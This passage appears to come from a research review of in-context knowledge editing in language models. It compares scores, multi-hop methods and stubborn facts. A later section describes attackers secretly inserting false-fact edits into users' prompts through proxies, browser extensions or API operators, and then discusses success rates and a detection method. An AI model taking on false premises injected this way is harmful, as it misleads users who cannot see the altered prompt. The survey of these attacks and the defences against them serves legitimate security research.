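Another way to protect a neighbouring fact is to keep the edit out of the prompt when the question is about something else. Zheng and colleagues had suggested storing edits outside the model. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) presents a system that does this, called LightEdit. It finds the five stored edits most similar to a question and uses a small classifier to select the relevant ones. If none are relevant, the unedited model answers the question.

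If an edit is relevant, LightEdit adds it to the prompt and makes the old answer less likely. It takes the log probability that the model assigns from memory to the old answer's first token, multiplies it by 0.2 and subtracts the result from the token's log probability under the new prompt. The model weights stay the same, but the operator needs access to token probabilities.

After 1,000 edits on zsRE, LightEdit with Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer in 95.4% of cases and left 99.7% of unrelated answers unchanged. Only 46.1% of unrelated answers stayed the same without the classifier that decides whether an edit applies, and edit success fell to 89.8% without the adjustment to the old answer. The classifier was right on every zsRE case but on only 83% of CounterFact cases, so its task is harder when neighbouring questions resemble the edit.

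### Why one method has such different scores

Jung and colleagues also tested IKE and got very different results from the two papers on trained retrievers. The table includes UniEdit, a newer dataset of about 311,000 edits from many subject areas, because Jung and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both ran IKE on it. "Unrelated facts" refers to each paper's own measure of side effects.

| Source of the IKE result | Dataset | Model | Edit success (%) | Paraphrase success (%) | Unrelated facts (%) |
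|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* | zsRE | Llama 3.1 8B | 30 | 22 | 49 |
| Wang and colleagues | zsRE | Not named | 64 | 50 | 19 |
| Jung and colleagues | zsRE | Probably Llama 3.1 8B | 99.8 | 84.9 | 65.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | UniEdit | Llama 3.2 3B | 39.3 | 27.6 | 11.0 |
| Jung and colleagues | UniEdit | Not named | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

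The choice of model is unlikely to explain the gap between 30% and 99.8% on zsRE. Jung and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.1 8B, though they used the base version, and the DR-IKE experiments mostly used instruction-tuned versions. The number of edits doesn't explain the gap either, since IKE's edit success was still 99.7% when Jung and colleagues put ten edits in the prompt.

Differences in scoring probably explain some of the disagreement. DR-IKE counted a success only when the model output the new answer. Jung and colleagues define their measure just as strictly, but they seem to have given partial credit, most likely by using the common token-by-token rule. They tested 1,000 cases per dataset, so all-or-nothing scoring would give multiples of 0.1%, but their unedited Llama model scored 28.45%.

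Pohl and colleagues tested how much the scoring rule matters by scoring the same edits in several ways. They gave GPT-J 16 edits at a time in the prompt, without demonstrations, and averaged accuracy over each dataset's test questions. On zsRE, accuracy was 76.4% when scored token by token and 65.6% when they searched the generated text for the answer. On CounterFact, it was 79.4% when they compared the probabilities of two answers, 51.1% when they searched the text, and 39.1% token by token. The weight-editing method MEMIT beat in-context editing on CounterFact when they compared probabilities, but lost under the other two rules.

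Scores from searching generated text can also be wrong, because a long answer can mention the target by accident. In one example, the target for the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" was "Rome". The model wrote about his career in parliament and then mentioned that he was born in Rome, so the search counted the answer as correct.

DR-IKE's scores are another sign that the scoring rule matters. The original paper reports 33% edit success on zsRE, while Wang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that paper, report 77%. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one, which is much easier to achieve than the original standard. They may also have used a different model, so the 44-point gap may not be due to the scoring rule alone.

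Even so, scoring can't be the whole explanation, since IKE scored only 64% under this easier rule. The demonstrations may be the other main cause. When Youssef and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B an edit without demonstrations, it produced the new zsRE answer 98.7% of the time, under a rule that is harder to satisfy than comparing two probabilities. If a model can do this but then fails on a third or more of edits, the rest of the prompt has probably misled it.

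Wang and colleagues' UniEdit results support the same conclusion. On the same model and with the same rule, a simple prompt to imagine that the new fact was true had 81.7% edit success, compared with 39.3% for IKE. The simple prompt did worse than IKE on rewordings and unrelated facts, but its edit success shows that the model could repeat an edit given in the prompt.

The demonstrations probably did harm for two reasons. One is that zsRE contains fewer examples that resemble a given edit. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* reports that the average similarity between an edit and its nearest candidates was 0.40 on zsRE and 0.57 on CounterFact. The other reason is the format. In the example that Wang and colleagues print, each demonstration is a single sentence, such as "Andrey Malakhov spoke the language French". Zheng and colleagues' demonstrations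 had a new fact followed by a question and its answer, which showed the model how the answer depended on the new fact. If the tested prompts looked like the printed example, they couldn't show the model this dependence, which is what makes IKE work.

The most plausible explanation is therefore that strict scoring and poor demonstrations both lowered the 30% result, while partial credit raised the 99.8% result somewhat. Nobody has changed one factor at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The 30% figure also comes from only 100 test cases, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 22% and 40%. DR-IKE's three-point advantage over IKE on zsRE is well within that margin.

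The column for unrelated facts is even less comparable across papers. Jung and colleagues checked whether an answer stayed the same after the edit, right or wrong, so their unedited model scores 100% by definition. Youssef and colleagues checked whether the answer was correct, and their unedited Llama 3 8B scored 39% on zsRE.

### Whether a high score means that a fact was learned

A model might repeat a new answer in the test's format but give the old one elsewhere, which Gu and colleagues call surface compliance. They tested for it after weight edits to Llama 3 8B, using 1,000 zsRE facts. Before editing, they recorded the model's answer for each fact and had the model write a passage supporting it. They kept the fact only if the model gave the same answer after reading that passage. After editing, they told the model to rely on its memory and choose between the old and new answers. Some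 versions included "uncertain" as a third option.

The scoring rule mattered here too. Without teacher forcing, the three methods' edit success fell by 18 to 31 points, to 78.0% for AlphaEdit, 72.5% for RLEdit and 58.5% for UltraEdit. In the multiple-choice test, AlphaEdit's model chose the new answer 79.4% of the time, about as often as it had generated that answer. RLEdit's model chose it only 41.9% of the time and UltraEdit's 37.3%, compared with 33.7% for the unedited model, so most of the apparent success of those two methods disappeared when the format changed.

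These results show that an edit can work for an open question and fail when the old answer is offered next to the new one. Gu and colleagues go further and conclude that the edits never replaced the underlying memory. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a second behavioural test, because multiple choice adds errors of its own. The unedited model chose the new answer for a third of the facts on which it had consistently given a different one.

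The study put passages in the prompt, though it didn't test in-context edits in their usual form. When the unedited model was given a passage supporting the new answer, it chose that answer 88.5% of the time, more often than any edited model did without a passage. The effect of text in the prompt therefore seems to carry over fairly well to the multiple-choice format. A passage can also undo an edit. After an AlphaEdit weight edit, adding a passage that supported the old answer reduced how often the model chose the new one from 79.4% to 5.9%. The unedited model, when given a passage supporting the old answer, chose the new one 14.0% of the time.

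### Which models the evidence covers

Most of these results come from small open models released between 2021 and 2024, even when the paper is from 2026. Youssef and colleagues tested models of 6 to 14 billion parameters, and Jung and colleagues used GPT-J and Llama 3.1 8B. Gu and colleagues stopped at 8 billion parameters because one editing method needed nearly 80 gigabytes of memory at that size. None of the papers tested a frontier model from 2026.

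The newest of these models is Qwen3-4B, from 2025, which Wang and colleagues tested on CounterFact. IKE reached 98.7% edit success and 94.7% paraphrase success on it, but only 46.3% neighbour success, which MO-IKE raised to 53.0%. If newer models follow this pattern, it will be easy to make an edit succeed but still hard to stop it from changing the model's answers about other facts.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, the one large commercial model in this group, fits that pattern less neatly. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* reports that IKE had 69% edit success on Gemini, with 52% on paraphrases and 57% on neighbouring facts, all lower than on Llama 3.1 8B in the same paper. DR-IKE raised edit success to 91% and paraphrase success to 83%, so Gemini could use the new facts, but success on neighbouring facts fell to 46%.

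## Questions that need several steps, and facts that resist the edit

A model with near-perfect edit success may still fail a question like "What is the official language of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" When asked only for the tower's city, the model can copy the new answer, Rome, from the prompt. The answer to the language question, Italian, isn't in the edit, so the model has to combine the edit with two facts from memory, that Rome is in Italy and that Italy's official language is Italian. Researchers call this a multi-hop question, with one hop for each fact.

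### Where the old fact can return

If the model writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought), the correct steps are Rome, Italy, Italian. The old fact can return at any point. At the start, the model may recall Paris, or skip the city and recall that the tower is in France, a separate stored fact that the edit doesn't mention. After writing "Rome", it may go back to Paris because "Rome" conflicts with its stored knowledge. It may also jump from the tower straight to French, because the two often appear together in its training text. Any of these errors carries through to the end, since each step builds on the one before.

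A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the edit. If the edit had moved the Eiffel Tower to Lyon, a model that ignored it would still correctly answer "French" when asked which language is spoken in the tower's city, because French is spoken in both Paris and Lyon.

### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

Cohen and colleagues (2024) call the changes that one edit should cause in related facts "ripple effects", and their RippleEdits dataset measures them with 5,000 examples. Their baselines included a bare edit. Zhong and colleagues (2023) published MQuAKE, which has 11,086 examples built around multi-hop questions. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, summarise both papers as finding that in-context edits handled these questions better than weight edits.

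Zhong and colleagues also proposed MeLLo, a method that stores the edits outside the model. MeLLo prompts the model to split a question into smaller ones and answer the first, then searches the stored edits for one that contradicts the answer. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model would answer "Paris", MeLLo would find the Rome edit, and the model would continue with "Which country is Rome in?"

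MeLLo performs poorly on newer models. When Wang, Su and colleagues ran it on Llama 3.1 8B, it answered 57.7% of the MQuAKE questions based on real changes, but only 11.0% of those based on false edits. On Qwen2.5-14B, it answered 1.2% of the false-edit questions. The scoring was generous, since each MQuAKE question comes in three wordings and only one had to be answered correctly. In the earlier *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) blame MeLLo's strict instructions and handwritten examples, which suit some models much better than others. So some of these failures probably occurred because the models had trouble with the prompt's format, not with the edited facts.

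### When correct facts don't help

Feng and colleagues built their benchmark, TRACK, from true facts instead of invented ones. It has 500 questions in each of three areas. WIKI questions, such as where the current British prime minister's spouse was born, follow chains of facts from Wikidata as of September 2025. CODE questions require programs that use particular versions of software libraries, and MATH questions require several steps of calculation. On average, a question depends on four or five facts.

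The researchers first asked each model about every fact separately to find the ones it didn't know. They then posed the full question, once alone and once followed by the correct versions of the missing facts, which amounts to a bare edit with several facts. The main score, Holistic Pass, requires a correct final answer and reasoning that includes every necessary fact.

| Model | WIKI, no facts (%) | WIKI, facts added (%) | CODE, no facts (%) | CODE, facts added (%) | MATH, no facts (%) | MATH, facts added (%) |
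|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 4.1 | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | 7.3 | 15.3 | 16.8 | 40.5 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 18.1 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5 | 83.6 | 17.4 | 18.3 | 48.3 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.7 | 80.5 | 24.7 | 28.2 | 63.0 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3 | 77.7 | 27.2 | 27.8 | 68.8 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 | 70.8 | 35.9 | 36.8 | 79.3 | 86.4 |

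Feng and colleagues report that giving a model updated facts can make it perform worse than giving it none, but the table offers little support for this claim. Five of the 21 scores fell when the researchers added the facts, but by at most 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Most scores rose only a little, and the large gains were all on WIKI, with the Qwen models and GPT-4.1-mini.

Oddly, Llama 3.2 11B gained almost nothing on WIKI when given the missing facts, while the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B went from 4.5% to 83.6%. Feng and colleagues attribute Llama's result to a failure to integrate the new facts, but a gap that wide might also come from differences in how the two model families handle the prompt.

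Clear losses did appear with more elaborate methods. MeLLo reduced Qwen3 8B's Holistic Pass on MATH from 68.8% to 49.5%, and its share of correct final answers fell by a similar amount. When the Qwen models received the facts and could think longer, Holistic Pass on MATH fell from 48.3% to 7.1% for the 1.7B model and from 63.0% to 36.5% for the 4B model. Yet their shares of correct final answers rose, from 58.6% to 75.6% and from 74.1% to 87.5%. They were solving more problems with reasoning that left out some required facts. Some of those facts may not have been needed, since the two models that checked the dataset rated only 88% of them necessary on average. The baseline apparently had neither the facts nor the longer thinking, so the comparison changes two things at once.

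The evidence of harm is stronger when corrections accumulate. Feng and colleagues put the missing facts from 10, 100 or 500 questions into one prompt and measured Holistic Pass again. These are the WIKI results:

| Model | No facts (%) | Own facts only (%) | Facts from 10 questions (%) | From 100 (%) | From 500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5 | 83.6 | 59.3 | 46.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.7 | 80.5 | 75.5 | 67.0 | 58.8 |
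| Qwen3 4B, longer thinking | 7.7 | 46.9 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3 | 77.7 | 62.3 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, longer thinking | 10.3 | 73.6 | 45.6 | 24.9 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 71.4 | 70.8 |

With longer thinking and the largest set of facts, Qwen3 4B did worse than with no facts. GPT-4.1-mini hardly changed, nor did o4-mini, a reasoning model that Feng and colleagues treated as its thinking counterpart. The added facts belonged to other questions, so the model had to find the relevant facts as well as accept them. Youssef and colleagues had found that single-fact edits still worked almost perfectly with 100 other edits in the prompt, at least with their trained tokens. Answers that depend on a chain of facts seem much more easily disrupted.

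MeLLo, which searches for one fact at a time, didn't solve the problem. With the largest set, Qwen3 4B scored 26.6% with MeLLo, well below the 58.8% it reached with every fact in the prompt.

Feng and colleagues looked for the first required fact missing from each answer to see where the reasoning broke down. These first failures made up 7.9% to 14.6% of all facts, depending on the area, and another 7.6% to 32.2% were missing after an earlier failure. On CODE, o4-mini's reasoning contained every required fact 77.0% of the time, but its Holistic Pass was only 40.6%. Models also sometimes reached the right answer without all the facts. Llama 3.2 11B gave the right final answer to 34.0% of WIKI questions with a Holistic Pass of 13.1%. Feng and colleagues explain that a model can name a former president and still be right about where the president's spouse was born.

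TRACK is a slightly weaker test of knowledge conflict than its name suggests. Many of the WIKI facts are newer than the models' training data, so a model may have had no firm answer for the correction to replace. That could be one reason the gains on WIKI were so large.

### Planning first and editing afterwards

Wang, Su and colleagues suspected that an edit disrupts the reasoning itself. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 300 multi-hop questions from MQuAKE, first with the original facts and then with the edited ones. Accuracy fell from 55.0% to 6.0% with MeLLo and from 61.0% to 3.7% with MEMIT, a weight-editing method.

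They also compared the steps the model took. An edit should change the answers along the way but leave the list of relations alone: for the Eiffel Tower question it would still be city, country, language. If r₁ᵢ and r₂ᵢ are the i-th relations before and after the edit, and the two lists have lengths n and m, the similarity is

Similarity = Σ sim(r₁ᵢ, r₂ᵢ) / max(n, m),

where sim compares the meanings of two relations and the sum runs over the length of the shorter list. A score of 1 means that the steps stayed the same. MEMIT scored 0.29 and MeLLo 0.34. In one example, the edit named Hendrik Lorentz as the author of Shakespeare's First Folio, and the question asked for the official language of the author's country. After reading the edit, the model wrote that the fact was incorrect, set about fixing it, and never reached an answer.

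The remedy that Wang, Su and colleagues propose, DecKER, has the model write the plan before it sees any edit. For the Eiffel Tower question the plan might be:

1. The Eiffel Tower is in the city A.
2. A is in the country B.
3. The official language of B is C.

DecKER then fills the blanks in order, searching the stored edits at each step. If the best match scores above 1.5 and beats the runner-up by more than 0.1, DecKER copies that edit's new object into the blank. If the match fails both tests, the model fills the blank from memory, with a hint about the type of answer, such as "country". If it passes only one, the model judges whether the edit applies. DecKER would therefore put "Rome" in the first blank without relying on the model to accept the edit.

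The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. RAE retrieves chains of facts from a knowledge graph, and EditCoT is the group's earlier method.

| Method | MQuAKE, false edits (%) | MQuAKE, real changes (%) | RippleEdits, popular (%) | RippleEdits, random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 6.8 | 44.1 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| MeLLo | 11.0 | 57.7 | 25.8 | 32.7 |
| EditCoT | 36.0 | 74.6 | 31.6 | 22.3 |
| RAE | 54.3 | 50.9 | 20.6 | 17.0 |
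| DecKER, one plan | 57.8 | 80.9 | 46.6 | 46.1 |

DecKER scored highest on all four sets, though its lead over RAE on false edits was small. RAE normally uses Wikidata for unedited facts too, but Wang, Su and colleagues removed that access to make the comparison fair. Generating six plans and choosing the best made little difference on Llama but raised Qwen2.5-7B from 42.1% to 49.8% on the false edits. On GPT-4o-mini, DecKER answered 69.7% of 300 questions and MeLLo answered 11.0%.

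The method depends on the plan having a step that matches the edit. If the model had planned "The Eiffel Tower is in the country B", the search might not match that step to an edit about Rome, and the model would then fill in France. A fixed plan also can't adapt when the new fact changes which steps the question needs.

### Revising the chain of thought

EditCoT works in the opposite order. The unedited model answers the question from memory and writes a chain of thought leading to that answer. EditCoT then searches the stored edits using each step as a query, and the model classifies the retrieved edits as contradicting the step, supporting it or irrelevant. If an edit contradicts a step, a second model, trained for this on a few hundred examples, rewrites the chain to fit the new fact. EditCoT repeats the search with the new chain until it finds no contradictions or reaches a limit, and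 the original model then answers from the final chain.

On MQuAKE's false edits, EditCoT reached 35.4% with Llama 3 8B, against 10.0% for MeLLo and 9.7% for plain retrieval-augmented generation. With GPT-4o on a sample of 300 questions, EditCoT reached 45.0% and plain retrieval 12.0%. Simply retrieving the edits and putting them in the prompt therefore worked poorly even with a much stronger model. RAE, which had full access to Wikidata in this comparison, beat EditCoT on both models, with 54.1% on Llama 3 8B and 59.7% on GPT-4o.

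Both of EditCoT's main parts improved its accuracy. On a 300-question sample with Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell from 40.3% to 32.3% without the check for contradictions, and to 29.7% when an untrained model did the rewriting. The check also protects facts that no edit should affect. On questions about those facts, the unedited model was right 65.2% of the time, compared with 59.7% for EditCoT and 34.3% for plain retrieval.

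Wang, Su and colleagues tested a way to save effort by looking for an edit only when the model seemed unsure of its answer. They sampled several answers and treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. This method triggered an edit in only 37% of cases, compared with 95% for EditCoT's own check, because the model gave its outdated answers consistently.

In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced EditCoT's two models with one that they trained once to reason from retrieved edits. It took 1.9 seconds on average to answer, compared with 4.1 for EditCoT. The training data included part of MQuAKE, and the paper reports edit and neighbour success instead of multi-hop accuracy, so its scores can't be compared with DecKER's.

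### Stubborn stored facts

These methods reorganise the reasoning, but an edit can also fail when the model predicts a single word. In *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined logits, the scores a model gives each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. An edit in the prompt usually raised the new answer's logit a great deal and left the old answer's about the same or somewhat lower. They called a fact stubborn when the old answer still scored highest.

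One of their examples on Llama 2 7B has the edit "The official language of France is English":

| | Logit without the edit | Logit with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| French | 19.266 | 17.578 |
| English | 12.211 | 17.062 |

The edit closed most of the gap, but French still won by 0.516. Bi and colleagues' method, DeCK, runs the model on the question with and without the edit and favours the tokens that the edit made more likely. Let P_E be the model's distribution over the next token with the edit in the prompt, after a boost to tokens related to the edit, and P_B its distribution without the edit. DeCK scores each token x as

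F(x) = log P_E(x) − γ · log P_B(x), if P_E(x) ≥ λ · max P_E,

F(x) = −∞ otherwise.

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The constant γ sets how strongly DeCK penalises what the model would have predicted from memory, and Bi and colleagues set it to 0.2. The second line removes tokens that were very unlikely even with the edit, because the subtraction could otherwise promote them. With λ at 0.01, a token is kept only if its probability is at least 1% of the top token's.

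In the example, French led by 7.055 without the edit. Subtracting a fifth of that, 1.411, more than closes the remaining gap of 0.516, so English would win even without the boost. The subtraction is not enough in another of the paper's cases, where the edit placed London in Australia. "Europe" led "Australia" by 13.657 before the edit and by 4.636 after it. The subtraction would reduce that lead by only 2.731, so Europe would stay ahead. Without the boost, Australia would also fall just below the 1% threshold and drop out completely.

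Bi and colleagues tested DeCK together with their own version of IKE on MQuAKE, using demonstrations that showed multi-hop reasoning. When the prompt contained only the edits for the question being asked, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 84.6% on Llama 2 13B and from 31.6% to 54.7% on Llama 3 8B. On a harder subset, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 14.3% to 45.7%.

The gains were much smaller when the system had to find the right edits among all those in the dataset. On Llama 2 7B, IKE's accuracy dropped from 85.4% to 20.7% in this setting, and DeCK raised it only to 22.4%. DeCK helped MeLLo more, raising its accuracy from 32.6% to 43.1%. For an operator with many edits, finding the right one may therefore be a bigger problem than facts that resist editing.

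DeCK is also sensitive to γ. With γ set to 0.5, Llama 2 13B scored 48.5%, worse than IKE without DeCK. Generating text with DeCK took about 1.6 times as long, and the operator needs access to token probabilities, as with LightEdit's similar adjustment.

Bi and colleagues suggest that larger and better-trained models have more facts that resist editing, because plain IKE did worse on Llama 2 13B than on the 7B model and worse still on Llama 3 8B. Three models from one family are weak evidence. The models also differ in how their developers trained them to follow prompts, which could produce the same pattern.

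### Stating the new fact and then denying it

A model can also give the new answer and retract it a sentence later. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, describe a Llama 3.1 8B model whose weights had been edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model first answered Rome, then denied it and went back to answering Paris. A test that checks only the first few words would count that edit as a success.

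Li and colleagues measured how often this happened after weight edits, using another language model as the judge. On direct questions, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 4.1% to 29.3% across editing methods. They then asked a harder question that offered both answers and told the model to describe the subject before choosing. When a denial on either question counted, the rate reached 47.3% for one method and nearly 30% for AlphaEdit.

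Damage from the edits could have caused this, so Li and colleagues also tested unedited models. They wrote the new fact at the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. Qwen2.5-7B then denied the statement in 95.6% of cases. When the prompt also contained a short story explaining the change, the rate fell to 6.6%. For the Eiffel Tower, such a story might say that workers had dismantled the tower and moved it to Rome under a diplomatic agreement.

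Li and colleagues conclude that isolated facts are bound to clash with the rest of what a model has learned. The 95.6% figure supports this less than it seems to, because the prompt didn't ask the model to accept the new fact, and most users would want a false sentence corrected. The experiment also didn't test the usual form of in-context edit, which puts the new fact before the question, often with an instruction to assume it. The effect of the story is more useful to someone writing such edits, because it suggests that a model is less likely to reverse a change when it is given a reason for it. However, the story also adds detail and repeats the new fact, which may account for some of the effect.

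They then trained models to give the same answers without the story as with it, much like the context distillation of Snell and colleagues. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B reached 75.3% accuracy on two-hop MQuAKE questions with false edits and denied its own answer in 5.8% of cases. After AlphaEdit, the figures were 31.3% and 30.8%. But fewer denials didn't always mean better reasoning. CaKE, which trains on extra multi-hop examples, reached 87.8% accuracy with a denial rate of 28.6%. With similar extra examples, Li and colleagues' method had a denial rate of 2.2% but an accuracy of 77.3%.

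## In-context edits written by an attacker

An attacker can add an in-context edit that the user never sees. Suppose a user types "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?" and software between the user and the model adds an edit that places the tower in Rome. The user sees only the question and the model's answer, "Rome". This attacker writes directly into the prompt, whereas a poisoned passage reaches the model only if a search step retrieves it.

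### Who could add the text

In their work on reversing edits, Youssef and colleagues assume that the user reaches the model through an API, and that either the API's operator or an outsider adds the editing prompt. Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Falsehoods*, note that the prompt could also be added in a browser extension or proxy server. They point out that companies often sign a model's responses cryptographically, so that software can check where they came from, but leave the user's query unsigned. An attacker who alters the query can therefore produce a false response in the model's usual style without breaking the signature, as rewriting the response itself would.

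Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that knowledge editing suits attackers because free software makes it easy, it needs little data or computing power, and it leaves the model's other behaviour mostly intact. Most of their examples are weight edits, where the attacker publishes an altered model for people to download. An attacker who uses in-context edits has to stay between the user and the model, but doesn't need the weights and so can also attack proprietary models.

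### How often malicious edits succeed

*Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared a bare edit with ROME and fine-tuning on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some false claims were about everyday subjects, such as the claim that vaccines contain microchips, and others were about specialist ones, such as the function of a type of bone cell. For the everyday claims, the models gave the false answer 92% of the time on average after the bare edit, compared with 74% after ROME and 60% after fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with 76% for the bare edit and 90% for ROME.

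The bare edit worked almost as well for specialist claims, at 89%. But when the question used another name for the subject, the edit succeeded only 53% of the time, compared with 85% for everyday claims. The models may not have recognised the alternative technical terms. Chen and colleagues also injected single stereotyped statements about gender, race and other attributes. Injecting one through a weight edit made Llama 3 8B's answers to unrelated questions more biased too. The bare edit had a much smaller effect on those answers.

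*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark built from this and other datasets. It covers misinformation, bias, and safety violations, the last meaning edits that lead the model to produce unsafe or unethical output. The methods tested include IKE, the weight-editing methods ROME, MEMIT and Knowledge Neurons, and several systems for multi-hop questions. The paper reports that the same pattern held for all three kinds of harm, but it gives success rates only for false facts.

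On single-step questions, IKE's edit success ranged from 60.3% on Llama 3 8B to 100% on GPT-2 XL. ROME did better on four of the five open models, and its success ranged from 83.2% to 99.4% across all five. IKE did better on multi-hop questions, where it led to the answer that followed from the false facts in 30.1% to 46.5% of cases, compared with 16.7% to 24.3% for ROME.

Mao and colleagues conclude that in-context methods consistently beat weight edits on edit success. That conclusion depends on WISE, which they count as in-context and which scored above 99% on four of the five models. Youssef and colleagues describe WISE as storing new facts in a cache that the model uses for related questions, so an attacker who can only add text to a prompt couldn't use it. The relevant method for that attacker is IKE, which is weaker than ROME at planting a single answer but better at getting the model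 to reason from it.

In-context editing becomes less accurate as the number of edits grows, for attackers as well as operators. On DeepSeek-R1, IKE's multi-hop score fell from 28.9% with one edited case to 12.5% with 3,000. The drop probably matters less to an attacker, who may need only one false fact.

Both studies call malicious edits stealthy because the edited models did about as well as before on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. This is weak evidence for in-context edits, because a false sentence about vaccines shouldn't much change the answers to unrelated questions, such as arithmetic. The two sets of results also aren't fully independent, since Mao and colleagues' figures for bias edits on Llama 3 8B match those of Chen and colleagues, including the standard deviations. A better argument for stealth is that an attacker who intercepts prompts can add the edit only to chosen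 questions.

### Are stronger models easier to mislead?

Mao and colleagues report that stronger models such as GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were generally more susceptible than smaller or older ones. They suggest that better reasoning doesn't protect a model from false premises, and in some cases may help a false fact spread through a chain of reasoning. IKE is the only method they ran on both the open models and the larger commercial ones, so it gives the fairest comparison. These are its results on MQuAKE's false edits:

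| Model | Individual false facts adopted (%) | Multi-hop answers that followed the edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6 | 36.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.0 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.3 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87.0 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4 | 93.2 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.4 | 28.9 |

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 did adopt individual false facts more often than four of the five open models. But GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model and easily the weakest of the eight, adopted them most often. The multi-hop column goes against the explanation, because the three larger models carried the false facts through to the final answer less often than any of the open ones.

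Results from MeLLo, DeepEdit and PokeMQA, which are designed for multi-hop questions, give the explanation some support. Their multi-hop scores were 5 to 8 points higher on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and PokeMQA reached about 70% on both GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1. However, Mao and colleagues ran these methods only on the three larger models, and a stronger model may score higher only because it follows a complicated procedure more reliably. An attacker would also need to control the whole procedure, not just add text before a question.

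Fastowski and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. They took questions that each model had answered correctly and added a false statement about the answer, a statement from an unrelated question, or an instruction to answer incorrectly. The table shows the share of answers that became wrong, averaged over three question sets.

| Model | False statement (%) | Unrelated statement (%) | Instruction to answer wrongly (%) |
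|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.2 | 17.4 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.3 | 17.7 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 33.6 | 52.5 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 43.8 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.5 | 21.9 | 45.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 64.9 | 38.8 | 75.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 69.6 | 30.3 | 50.3 |

GPT-4o was the hardest to mislead with a false statement. An unrelated sentence caused just as many errors, so GPT-4o may rarely have relied on the false one. Phi-3.5-mini, the smallest model, gave a wrong answer more than two-thirds of the time. Size doesn't fully explain these differences, since Llama 3.1 8B resisted false statements much better than the larger but older Llama 2 13B.

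The two studies' results may conflict because they used different kinds of prompt. IKE's demonstrations set up a pattern for the model to continue, which makes them closer to an instruction than to a claim. GPT-4o was much more vulnerable to an instruction than to a false statement, and GPT-4o mini was the most vulnerable of all. So a stronger model may be better at rejecting a false claim about something it knows, but also more likely to follow a prompt that tells or shows it how to answer. Nobody has tested this directly with the same facts in both formats. The evidence is also old, as the newest of these models, DeepSeek-R1, came out in early 2025.

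### Detecting an edit from ten probabilities

A user who can't see the full prompt may be able to detect an edit from its effect on the output. Youssef and colleagues expected edits to produce answers with unusually high confidence. In GPT-2 XL, the rank of the final answer stopped changing after layer 29 when the prompt contained an IKE edit, but kept changing until the last layer when it didn't.

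Their detector uses only the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens, which some commercial APIs return. It doesn't need the prompt, the weights or even the tokens themselves. If p₁ to p₁₀ are the ten probabilities, the detector estimates

P(edited) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁p₁ + … + w₁₀p₁₀))),

where training on labelled examples sets the constant b and the weights w₁ to w₁₀. This is logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. The researchers used 2,000 CounterFact questions, each with and without an IKE prompt, and split the 4,000 examples equally between training and testing.

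| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 88.3 | 84.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-J | 82.7 | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.2 | 86.1 | 83.0 |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that contained an edit, recall is the share of edited prompts that the detector flagged, and F1 is their harmonic mean. Half the test prompts contained an edit, which makes the precision much higher than it would be in ordinary use. The Llama figures imply that the detector also flagged about 21% of the unedited prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 contained a malicious edit, 100,000 prompts would produce about 86 correct warnings and 21,000 false ones.

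The comparison also does not show what the classifier learned to detect. The unedited prompts contained only a short question, while the edited prompts had 32 demonstrations before the question. Harmless examples or a retrieved document might change the probabilities in a similar way, but the test included neither.

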